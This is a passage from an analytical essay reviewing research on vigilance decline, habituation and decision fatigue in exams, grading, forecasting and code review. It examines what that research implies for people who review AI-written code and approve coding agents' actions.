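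The order of the tasks may have mattered too. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. If this result is reliable, a single correct solution was enough to undo the effect of seeing a failure, and time on task mattered little. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

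Survey evidence is mixed on whether reviewers have relaxed. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and 78 percent said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Of the 200 who described how their habits had changed, 125 mentioned more active checking, such as running the code themselves or testing unusual cases. One had stopped skimming AI-written tests and now checked them most closely. This counts against the idea that people simply become complacent about AI output.

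By contrast, 47 percent of respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey said they now fell short of their desired thoroughness more often than before, while 19 percent said less often. Both surveys could be right, because a suspicious reviewer can still run out of time. People may also overestimate their own care. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

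How carefully people review also seems to depend on what they are reviewing. A programmer may read an agent's code attentively but approve the commands that produced it without close review. Among the 105 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

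### Approvals over months

Yu and colleagues looked for habituation among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by coding agents in public software projects in the first half of 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6 percent in the later half. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 28 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 43 percent in the last tenth. Only 52 percent of the 400 became more approving, while 28 percent became less so and the rest did not change.

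Yu and colleagues expected the reviewers' comments to get worse as well. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether comments asked for something to be done. None of the four measures declined steadily. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Individual reviewers changed their style, but in different directions.

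The stable comments are some evidence against mindless approval, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because someone who approves a change without reading it may leave no comment to analyse. The rise in approvals is also ambiguous because the study did not measure whether the approved code contained more errors. Habituation would raise the approval rate, but so would justified trust, if the agents improved during those months or reviewers learned which kinds of change the agents handled well.

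In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34 percent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This is more direct evidence of a change in attention, but it relies on people remembering how careful they used to be.

Approval rates alone cannot distinguish habituation from a within-session decline or a prevalence effect. The three should differ in when reviewers miss errors and in what restores their performance:

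| Pattern | Start of a session | After a short break | Over weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-session decline | Normal detection | Detection recovers | No lasting change |
| Habituation | Already lower in people with many past reviews | Little recovery | Detection keeps falling, or settles at a low level |
| Prevalence effect | Already lower if the reviewer expects few errors | Little recovery | Changes only if errors become rarer or more common |

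Adams's observers, who slowed down within each session but not from one day to the next, fit the first row. Real reviewers could show all three patterns at once. To separate habituation from the prevalence effect, researchers would have to change the share of work that contains errors and see how quickly detection changes.

A prevalence effect can also look like a decline caused by time on task. Someone who doesn't know how often an agent proposes dangerous commands may conclude after 50 harmless ones that the danger is negligible. This could explain why the refusal rate fell from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment. Giving testers a ten-minute break after the fiftieth request would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the rate then rose back towards 17 percent, time on task would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 5 percent, the testers' expectations had probably changed.

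Premise 3 is therefore plausible for a long, steady queue of approval requests, but much weaker for a proof or a large code change. Reviewers of long documents, like some watchkeepers, look for rare signals and have to hold a lot in memory. But rarity can cause misses from the start, and memory load did the most harm in laboratory tasks that were also fast.

### When lighter checking makes sense

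Fewer errors can get through even when the miss rate rises. By Wolfe's figures, people searching 1,000 images miss 35 of 500 targets (7 percent) when prevalence is 50 percent, and 3 of 10 (30 percent) when prevalence is 1 percent. Better AI could likewise make reviewers miss a larger share of errors and still make the finished work safer, unless the volume of work or the harm from each remaining error grew enough to cancel the gain.

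Careful review also takes time that reviewers could spend on other work. Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes longer than a quick one and raises the chance of catching an error from 30 to 70 percent. If one change in ten contains an error, the extra time is worthwhile when a missed error would cause more than 20 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 500 minutes of extra work, or about eight hours. If one change in a hundred does, the threshold rises to about 83 hours. Few mistakes in an internal chart would cause that much work, but losing a customer database easily could.

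By this reasoning, lighter checking of a reliable system is often sensible. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In their framework, the most demanding form of oversight requires people both to trust a system when it works well and to intervene when it fails, so an overseer who objects to everything does not meet that standard.

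Some users seem to focus their attention where it matters. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents checked requests more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges.

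Other results are less reassuring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve some actions this way (70 percent, against 43 percent of those who knew of none). This link remained after the analysis adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Unless these developers had unusually good backups and other safeguards, they were not reserving close review for the riskiest work.

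Reviewers may also be unable to tell when a quick check has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place. The harm an error could do is therefore a better guide to when to stop reading than the reviewer's confidence. Anthropic has made automated approval the default for many users, but it still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

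## Hours of demanding judgement in exams, grading and forecasting

Premise 4 is that a reviewer's engagement, expertise and control over the pace do not cancel the vigilance decrement. Laboratory vigilance tasks are a poor test of this, because few people find a dial or a stream of digits absorbing. Sitting an exam, marking essays, forecasting a company's earnings and giving medical advice are closer to reviewing complex AI output. They require hours of hard thinking, and the results matter to somebody. If such work protects people from a decline, they should do about as well in the last hour as in the first.

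### Long exams

In Ackerman and Kanfer's *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 first-year university students each sat three versions of the SAT, the American college admission test, lasting three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. The researchers balanced the order across students so that practice favoured no version. Students felt more tired the longer they worked, but their average scores were higher in the longer sessions than in the shortest one. Personality, interests and motivation were better predictors of how tired students felt than test length was.

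Smaller studies have found similar results. *A Study of Fatigue Effects from the New SAT* (2004) randomly assigned 97 people to the existing SAT or to a longer version with an essay at the beginning or the end. The extra time may have made people feel tired, but the study found no effect on their performance. With about 32 people in each group, though, it could easily have missed any difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

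Jensen and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, compared the first and last 50 questions of three biology exams that each took students about two hours. Students did equally well on both halves of two exams. On the third, scores rose from 74 percent in the first half to 79 percent in the second, though the second half may have been easier.

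These results count against premise 4, because people who care about a hard task apparently can keep thinking accurately for hours. But an exam differs from a review because students have to answer every question. In most of the newer vigilance experiments, people became more cautious about reporting signals or had more lapses of attention. A reviewer can decide that a possible fault is not worth reporting, but a student cannot dismiss a difficult question that way. Long exams are therefore good evidence that the ability to reason lasts, but weaker evidence that people keep looking for faults when nothing prompts them.

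### Cognitive endurance

Economists call the ability to sustain performance on a demanding mental task cognitive endurance. Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, measured it in 1,636 pupils at six Indian primary schools. The pupils took listening, mathematics and abstract reasoning tests lasting 12 to 30 minutes. In the control group, the chance of a correct answer fell by 12 percent on average between the beginning and the end of a test. Harder questions or a lack of time can't explain this decline, because the researchers put the questions in random order and allowed ample time.

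This decline is about as quick as the one on Mackworth's clock, even though the children were solving problems. Offering some of them toys for high scores sharply improved their performance at the start of the test but did not reduce the decline. Wanting to do well was therefore not enough to prevent it, which supports premise 4, at least for young children.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether practice helps. Over several months, some pupils spent 10 to 20 hours, in 20-minute sessions, on either mathematics problems or puzzles without words or numbers. The control group had ordinary study periods with little sustained work. Practice of either kind reduced the decline in the second half of the tests by 22 percent, and the benefit was still there three to five months later. Pupils who had practised also got school marks about 0.09 standard deviations higher.

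If endurance grows with practice, a mathematician who has spent decades reading proofs should have a lot of it. Practice might explain why university students can sit a five-hour exam without doing worse as it goes on, while young children's performance declines within half an hour. But the training removed only about a fifth of the decline, and nobody has shown that more training would remove the rest. University students also differ from the general population, partly because they have done well on long exams.

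Older test takers can also do worse as a test goes on. Brown and colleagues analysed PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that varies the order of its sections, and found that pupils from poorer families were 25 percent less likely to answer a question correctly late in the test than early. Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, found that performance also tends to decline during a college admission exam. People with more endurance later earned more, and the difference in earnings was comparable to the one associated with ability. These findings may be compatible with Ackerman and Kanfer's, because a student can do worse on later questions in every session and still have the same average score in a long session as in a short one.

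### Later in the day

Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016), in *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, used test results from all children in Danish public schools over four school years. The class timetable and the availability of computers determined when each child took a test. Test times were therefore not random, but there is little reason to expect that weaker pupils took tests later. Scores fell by 0.9 percent of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day. A break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7 percent of a standard deviation.

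Both effects are tiny. A one-hour delay would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 49.6th, and a break would move the same pupil to about the 50.7th. The result is also about time of day, so it combines any tiredness from earlier lessons with hunger, daily rhythms and anything else that changes between morning and afternoon.

Questions later arose about the data in other papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where her collaborators explain where their data came from, Sievertsen says that only he had access to the Danish records and that Gino took no part in the analysis.

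Tiredness might also carry over from one day to the next. NBER's digest article *"Cognitive Fatigue" and Task Performance* (2013) describes a study by Ian Fillmore and Devin Pope of American students who took two Advanced Placement exams in the same year. Students with ten days between the exams were 8 percent more likely to pass both than students with one day. But they also had more time to revise, so rest may explain little of the difference.

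### Marking a pile of assignments

Markers, like reviewers, read other people's work and look for mistakes. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied marks from a large American university that uses the teaching software Canvas. Their main sample contained 10 million marks given by people. They measured the effect of a submission's position in the grading order among markers who had between 5 and 60 submissions of the same assignment to grade. The 50th to 60th submissions received marks 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, or two points lower on an assignment whose marks have a standard deviation of ten points. Later submissions also drew more negative and less polite comments.

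Canvas sorts submissions by surname, so the students marked late might have differed from those marked early. Pei and colleagues separately analysed markers whose order was largely unrelated to the alphabet and found the same pattern. When markers worked from Z to A, the disadvantage fell on students whose surnames came early in the alphabet. This is good evidence that position in the marking order matters, though markers chose the order themselves and could have left the weakest or most puzzling work until last.

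Markers who overlook a mistake usually give too high a mark, so a drop in marks is, on its face, the opposite of what a vigilance decrement would produce. Markers may have grown harsher, or may have learned the common mistakes and become better at finding them. They may also have overlooked more of what students had done right, which would lower the marks on any assignment where each correct step earns a point.

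Pei and colleagues tried to settle this by counting complaints. Students whose work was marked later were more likely to ask for a new mark, even allowing for the mark they had received, which the researchers took as a sign of poorer marking. But they ordered submissions by when each mark was last changed, so correcting a mark after a complaint would have moved that submission to the end of the order. Some complaints may therefore have caused the late position. This problem would not explain the lower marks, since students seldom ask for a mark to be reduced.

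In Bowdoin's *New Study Explores Alphabetical Ordering of Last Names and Grading Fairness*, Pei says the team suspects fatigue is a major cause. The records cannot confirm this because they don't measure how tired anyone was.

In *Hungry Professors?*, by contrast, Bergonzoli, Bieri and colleagues found that an oral exam's place in the sequence did not affect its mark in the way that earlier studies of judges had suggested. They studied law exams that a university had scheduled at random, and compared marks after allowing for differences between students, professors, days and courses.

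Vicario and colleagues (2025), in *Timing matters! Academic assessment changes throughout the day*, examined 104,552 oral exams at an Italian university. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, pass rates peaked around midday and were lower at 8 or 9 in the morning and at 3 or 4 in the afternoon. Accumulated tiredness could explain the afternoon drop but not the low morning rates. Pass rates depend on the students as well as the professors, and either could be at their best around noon.

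### Forecasts over a day

Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, tested whether financial analysts' forecasts become less accurate as the day goes on. They collected 386,924 forecasts of annual earnings per share from 2002 to 2015, which could be checked against the earnings that companies later reported. They then compared each forecast's error with the typical error of other analysts who covered the same company at about the same time.

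Analysts' forecasts became less accurate as they issued more of them in a day. Among forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, the second was estimated to be about 0.05 standard deviations less accurate than the first, and the fifth about 0.11 less accurate. The estimated effect was more than three times as large when the comparison also included differences between analysts and between days. Much of that larger estimate therefore comes from which analysts issue many forecasts and on which days.

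Analysts also took more shortcuts. Between the first and second forecasts of a day, the chance that an analyst reissued an old figure rose by 6.4 percentage points, and the chance of moving towards the consensus rose by 2.3 points. An analyst who reissues a forecast resembles a reviewer who approves quickly, in that both accept what is already there.

The study's weakness is that analysts chose the order of their work. The companies they dealt with early in the day tended to be smaller and to have fewer analysts following them. Hirshleifer and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may begin with the companies they know best, which would make early forecasts more accurate even if nobody tired. The results were similar when the researchers left out forecasts that followed an earnings announcement, but that exclusion removes only one source of better information.

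The number of forecasts is also only a rough measure of hours worked. For 255,613 forecasts, the analyst issued no others that day, so only the remaining 131,311 can show a change within a day. The database records when an analyst issued a forecast, which may be hours after the analyst worked it out.

A 2026 review, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, lists an analysis of 605,835 forecasts that also found declining accuracy. The larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation, but if analysts still chose which company to forecast first, their choice of order could explain the decline.

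### The parole judges

Hirshleifer and colleagues interpret their results as decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions lowers the quality of later ones. The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso. According to National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch*, eight judges, with an average of 22 years on the bench, each considered 14 to 35 requests a day, spending about six minutes per request. Two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After the break, the rate returned to 65 percent.

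If tiredness caused this, the effect would be far larger than any found in long exams. The first objection, made in a published reply cited by the psychology blog Mind Hacks (2016), was that the order of cases was not random. If prisoners without a lawyer tend to come last in a session and also have weaker cases, the approval rate would fall as the break approached, even if the judges never tired.

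Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the study overestimated the size of the effect. The timing of a break can raise the refusal rate just before it, even if the judge's standards stay the same. For example, a judge might be inclined to refuse 60 percent of requests at any hour. A refusal takes five minutes and an approval eight, and the judge can usually guess from the file which it will be. With six minutes left before lunch, the judge takes another case only if it looks like a refusal, so more than 60 percent of the cases in that last slot end in refusal.

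Later evidence is mixed. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, cite an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, as well as other studies of judges, some of which supported the effect and some of which did not.

### Nurses on the telephone

Many studies of decision fatigue come from medicine. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) describes earlier work in which doctors prescribed antibiotics more often as a shift went on, and opioids for back pain more often towards the end of the day. The usual interpretation is that a prescription is the easy way to end a visit, but patients who come late in the day may have different complaints from those who come in the morning.

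Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid this problem. They obtained records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses judged how urgently each caller needed care, from "wait" to "immediately". Calls went to nurses in an essentially random order. They had explored an earlier set of 203,100 judgements to work out a fair test, and they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the new data.

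The researchers expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent, which is the safe choice, and to rely more on their usual rating for each type of complaint. One test compared nurses on two shifts that overlap in the early afternoon. Those on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and handled about four. The other test compared calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, for nurses who had taken at least five calls in quick succession both before and after it.

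| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of being more tired | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a shift, against the start of one | Odds of giving the usual rating | 1.07 times as high | 0.94 to 1.20 |
| End of a shift, against the start of one | Urgency of the rating | +0.05 standard deviations | 0.00 to +0.10 |
| Before a break, against after it | Odds of giving the usual rating | 0.91 times as high | 0.77 to 1.06 |
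| Before a break, against after it | Urgency of the rating | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.10 to +0.02 |

If a fresh nurse gives the usual rating to half of callers, the first row implies that a nurse at the end of a shift gives it to about 52 percent, and at most about 55 percent. Before breaks, the estimates were in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue would produce.

In every test, Andersson and colleagues calculated that the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one in the expected direction. These ratios, called Bayes factors, make the result look more decisive than it is, because they depend on which effects the researchers considered possible beforehand. Here the range was extremely wide, with a standard deviation of 10 points for a rating that only runs from 0 to 4. When most of the effects considered are huge, a small real effect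 is hard to distinguish from none. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points instead, the urgency result at the end of a shift would favour an effect by about two to one, which is hardly any evidence either way.

Emil Persson, one of the researchers, had previously found that an orthopaedic clinic scheduled about 40 percent of the first patients in a half-day shift for surgery, but only about 20 percent of the last. The new study was designed to detect an effect half as large, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Its intervals make even an effect of that size very unlikely, but they don't rule out a much smaller one. The tests also used fewer calls than the headline figure, with at most 9,648 in the comparison of shifts and 3,794 in the comparison around breaks.

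In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of callers at around eight in the morning and 19.3 percent at around six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues think this is more likely because people call about different problems in the evening, when other clinics are closed, than because tired nurses play safe. A study that looked only at the time of day could therefore find decision fatigue where there may be none.

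### Which changes would mean missed errors?

A missed error is a failure of accuracy, but many of these studies measured something else:

| Measure | Where it was used | What it could show about missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exam answers, earnings forecasts | A direct counterpart, because somebody knows the right answer |
| Leniency | Marks, parole decisions | Little, unless somebody also knows which verdicts were right |
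| Use of a default | Usual urgency ratings, reissued forecasts | A warning sign if the reviewer's default is to approve |
| Speed | Length of calls | Nothing directly, but people may be using extra time to stay accurate |

Leniency is similar to the criterion in signal detection theory. A nurse could rate 16 percent of callers as highly urgent at both the start and the end of a shift, but pick the wrong callers more often at the end. Andersson and colleagues would have found no change, because they had no record of which callers needed urgent care. Their study is therefore good evidence against a large shift towards caution or habit, but it can't show that tired nurses recognise emergencies as well as rested nurses do.

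The direction of a shift also depends on which choice is easiest. For a parole judge, it is to refuse, which keeps things as they are. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, assumed that for family doctors it is to prescribe commonly overused drugs such as antibiotics. For a code reviewer, the easiest choice is usually to approve, since an objection needs an explanation and may start an argument. If decision fatigue exists, it could make judges stricter and reviewers more lenient, so the harsher marks in Canvas are no reason to expect tired reviewers to object more.

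The studies of accuracy are the most relevant to reviewing AI output, and their results vary by group. The Indian pupils' accuracy fell within half an hour on questions in random order, while the university students maintained theirs for more than five hours. Expert reviewers have more in common with the university students, so their reasoning is unlikely to decline steeply. The analysts are also experts, but the evidence that their accuracy declines is weaker because they chose the order of their forecasts.

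### What it costs to stay accurate

Ackerman and Kanfer's students felt more tired as they went on, but their scores were no lower in the longer sessions. This is possible because people can respond to tiredness by trying harder. A tired student may read a question twice, check a calculation again or resist a growing wish to leave. The answers stay as good, but each one takes more effort and perhaps more time.

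A reviewer who controls the pace can do the same. The careful programmer in the earlier example reads 12 pages an hour and catches 70 percent of errors, or about 0.8 an hour when one page in ten contains one. Three hours later, the programmer has to reread most paragraphs and needs eight minutes a page instead of five to keep the same hit rate, and so finds only about 0.5 errors an hour. If a deadline required 12 pages an hour, the programmer would have to read faster and would probably miss more errors.

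People who control their own pace may therefore slow down rather than become less accurate, and a count of missed errors alone would then not show the effect in premise 4. The evidence for this is thin. Calls to the Swedish nurses were very slightly longer before a break than after it, as expected if tired nurses need more time. But calls were slightly shorter at the end of a shift than at the start, and neither difference was large enough to matter in practice.

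People also have to think the extra effort is worthwhile. Students taking the SAT have a reason to keep going until the last question, because they lose marks for blank answers. A reviewer decides when to stop, and an approval doesn't show whether they read the last four files as carefully as the first.

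## Where and when code reviewers miss defects

Review tools such as GitHub and Gerrit list the files of a change in alphabetical order, and many programmers start at the top. If their care declines as they go, they should miss errors in the last files most often. Researchers have looked for this pattern in experiments and in the records of hundreds of thousands of reviews, so more is known about code review than about checking proofs or plans. People wrote most of the code in these studies, though, and reviewers may read an agent's code differently.

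### The first file and the last

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program. The change had five files of 44 to 63 lines each, and two of the files each contained a bug. In the "corner case" bug, the documentation promised a 10 percent discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. In the "missing break" bug, the program calculated the cost of shipping to the United Kingdom, then continued into the next case, which doubled the cost.

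Fregnan and colleagues randomized which of the two files each reviewer saw first and which last. They renamed the files so that the order still looked alphabetical, and they did not tell the reviewers that the code contained bugs. The bottom row of the table combines the results for both bugs.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
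| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The difference for the corner case bug is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011), but the difference for the missing break could easily be (p = 0.35). People often quote the first result as a 64 percent drop, which is the drop in the odds of finding the bug, from 34:22 to 18:32. The share of reviewers who found it fell by 41 percent.

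Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two bugs take different amounts of effort to find. To find the corner case, a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice that the two disagree. A missing break is a familiar pattern, and one participant, who had made the same mistake before, looked for it in every block of code where it could occur. This explanation fits Schneider and Shiffrin's idea that practice makes some detection automatic, and it would mean that position matters most for the errors that take the most thought to find. However, the experiment is too small to establish that position affected detection of the two bugs differently. Even if the effect were the same for both, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

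Experience in programming or reviewing did not reliably predict who found either bug. Most participants thought the file's position had not affected them (73 percent for the corner case, 76 percent for the missing break). Fregnan and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are unaware of the effect, but most of these participants may have been right. Moving the corner case file from first to last lowered detection by 25 percentage points, so it may have changed the result for only about one person in four.

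### Skipped files and skimmed files

On average, reviewers had the first file on the screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. Some may have stopped before reaching the last file, and others may have read it with less care. The averages can't separate these possibilities.

Suppose that three in ten reviewers never looked at the last file, and the rest read it just as they read the first. The group would then find 0.7 × 57 = 40 percent of the bugs in last files and spend an average of 0.7 × 8.6 = 6.0 minutes on the last file. These figures almost exactly match the real ones.

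If everyone reached the last file but spent less time on it, and each minute gave the same chance of finding a bug, people who find 57 percent in 8.6 minutes should find about 45 percent in 6.1 minutes. That is five points more than they actually found, a difference that could be chance in a group of this size. The calculation is rough, partly because people who find a bug keep the file open while they write about it, so finding more bugs in first files explains some of the extra time spent there.

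Under either explanation, a reviewer could be just as alert in the last minute as in the first. The experiment shows that reviewers spend less time on later files, but it doesn't show that they review less effectively in each minute. They might still stop early or speed up because they are tired, or because they decide they have done enough, as the opportunity cost account would predict.

Skipping may be more common in everyday work than in this experiment, because Fregnan and colleagues excluded participants who wrote no comments and finished in under ten minutes. They also kept links between distant files to a minimum, which made the effect of position easier to see. In real changes, reviewers can often use what they learned from earlier files to understand later ones, and the experiment removed that benefit.

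The two kinds of neglect need different remedies. A tool that marks which files a reviewer has opened would show which ones they skipped, but not which ones they only scrolled through. Another option is to guide the reviewer through the change. Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, tested a guide that stepped through the author's comments, and nobody skipped a change. But the test had only three participants and did not measure whether they found more errors. Jetzen and colleagues also noted that the guide could bias what reviewers write.

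Fregnan and colleagues suggest putting the most critical files first. Reviewers would probably then find more bugs in those files and fewer in the ones moved to the end, so this makes sense when an error in one file would do much more harm than an error in another. If two people review the change, one could start from the bottom. Suppose each finds 57 percent of bugs in the file they read first and 40 percent in the one they read last, and their misses are unrelated. If both start at the top, together they find about 81 percent of bugs in the first file but only 64 percent in the last. If they start at opposite ends, together they find 74 percent in each.

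### Comments and later bug fixes

Fregnan and colleagues also studied real reviews, using 219,476 pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project, from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 had received a review comment from a person. Among pull requests with up to ten files, later files received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. Under their model, the odds of receiving any comment in a five-file pull request were about a quarter lower for the last file than for the first.

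A review comment doesn't always identify an error, and a file without comments may have no defects, so Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, checked what happened to files after review. They analysed 330,343 merged pull requests, each with at least two files, from 182 projects in five programming languages. They counted a file as having a "latent bug" if the next pull request to change it did so in a bug-fixing commit, identified by words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in the description.

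By this measure, 56.7 percent of files in first position had a latent bug, compared with 61.5 percent of files in position 30. An increase would be expected if reviewers neglect later files, but the relationship is very weak. The average position was 8.95 for files with latent bugs and 8.58 for the others, and position accounts for about 0.05 percent of the variation in whether a file had one.

Even this weak relationship may have little to do with reviewers. Rahman and colleagues found latent bugs in more than 60 percent of files from pull requests with two or three files, 35 percent from those with ten, and more than 59 percent from those with 20 or more. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the rate for position 30 excludes the medium-sized pull requests that lower the rate for position 1. This could produce a rise between positions 1 and 30 even if position made no difference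 within any pull request.

A file's position in the list also doesn't reliably show when a reviewer read it. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by the same team, only 42 percent said they follow the default order. Others begin with the core logic, the largest changes or the tests. A reviewer who starts with the last file has spent no time on the task before reading it.

Alphabetical order also sorts files by kind, because projects name their folders systematically. Fregnan and colleagues point out that tests tend to come last and attract fewer comments wherever they appear. Rahman and colleagues suspect that shared components, which change and break often, tend to come early. That would raise the rate of later fixes near the top of the list and could hide part of a real position effect. They did not adjust for each file's complexity or how often it changed.

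The largest problem is that a later bug fix may either repair a fault that was there before the review or adapt the code to a requirement that nobody had at the time. The analysis included only files that a later pull request changed again, and it counted 57.5 percent of these 756,814 files as having a latent bug. It is hard to believe that reviewers missed a defect in so many of them. Rahman and colleagues checked 384 commits by hand and found that their keywords were accurate, but this shows only that the later commit fixed a bug, not that an attentive reviewer could have caught it earlier.

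They also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, a file with a 20 percent chance of a comment in a pull request with five files would have about a 9 percent chance in one with 15. This result concerns the size of the pull request, not the position of the file, and it could arise even if reviewers were just as careful with large pull requests. A reviewer who has three things to say about a change will comment on a smaller share of files when there are more of them. Large pull requests may also contain many routine edits, such as a renamed variable, that give reviewers little to discuss.

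Files with latent bugs were slightly more likely than others to have received comments. Reviewers may have sensed that these files were risky without finding the bugs, or may have discussed style and naming instead. Either way, comments on a file are not good evidence that reviewers caught its errors.

### The limits of 400 lines and one hour

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 400 lines at once and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Much of this advice comes from Smart Bear's study of code reviews at Cisco Systems. Smart Bear sells review software, and its own summary of the study appeared on AgileConnection. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over the ten months ending in May 2006. The developers used Smart Bear's product, Code Collaborator, which recorded how many lines they reviewed and how long they took.

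The main measure was defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines of code. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a sceptical blog post about the study, the company did not fully trust the defect records in its database. Its researchers instead read the discussions in a random sample of 300 reviews. They counted a code change as a defect if it would not have happened without the review, and they counted no defects in 61 percent of the sample.

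Reviewers found far fewer defects per line in reviews of more than 200 lines, and the company concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so a low rate can mean either that reviewers missed a lot or that there was little to find. Large changes may include more routine code, and some at Cisco must have been very large, since the 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each.

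Another part of the study had the same ambiguity. In about 15 percent of reviews, the author had annotated the code before the reviewer saw it, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these. Authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. After reading 300 such reviews, Smart Bear preferred the first explanation, because reviewers often disagreed with the notes or asked about other parts of the code. The blog's author found the second more convincing. The question matters for AI-written code because an agent can easily attach a confident explanation to every change.

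The study also found that reviewers caught a fairly constant number of defects per hour, typically about 15, whatever the size of the change. If two reviewers each find 15 defects in an hour, one in a change of 200 lines and the other in a change of 1,000, the first has found 75 defects per 1,000 lines and the second only 15. The lower density in large reviews could therefore come from spending less time on each line, so it is not evidence that reviewers had become worse at finding defects by the end.

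Smart Bear gave similar advice on speed. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while those who read more than 450 found fewer than average 87 percent of the time. Reading slowly probably helps people find more defects, but finding defects can also slow reviewers down, because they stop to describe them.

Independent research gives better support for reading slowly. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers record their own work and mistakes. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the analysis allowed for differences in programmers' ability. The programmers were reviewing their own code, so the best speed for reading an agent's code may be different. The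 result is about how fast people read, not how long they have been reading, so it doesn't show when reviewers should take a break.

The one-hour limit has the weakest basis. Smart Bear inferred it from two other limits, not from a fall in detection after an hour. The company reasoned that if people should review at most 400 lines at once, and at most 400 lines an hour, they should review for at most an hour. This does not follow, because 400 lines take at least an hour at the permitted speeds. Someone who reads them at 200 lines an hour respects both limits and takes two hours. The summary adds that performance on any task requiring concentration is known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes, which assumes what the study was supposed to show.

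The advice has since become more definite. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* now says that reviewing 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should uncover 70 to 90 percent of defects. The Cisco study could not have established such a figure without knowing how many defects the code contained. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, where the number was known, participants reviewed a change of fewer than 300 lines and found 48 percent of the seeded bugs. They probably spent less than the recommended hour, so this isn't an exact test of SmartBear's figure, but it is a reason to doubt it.

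### Defects found per minute

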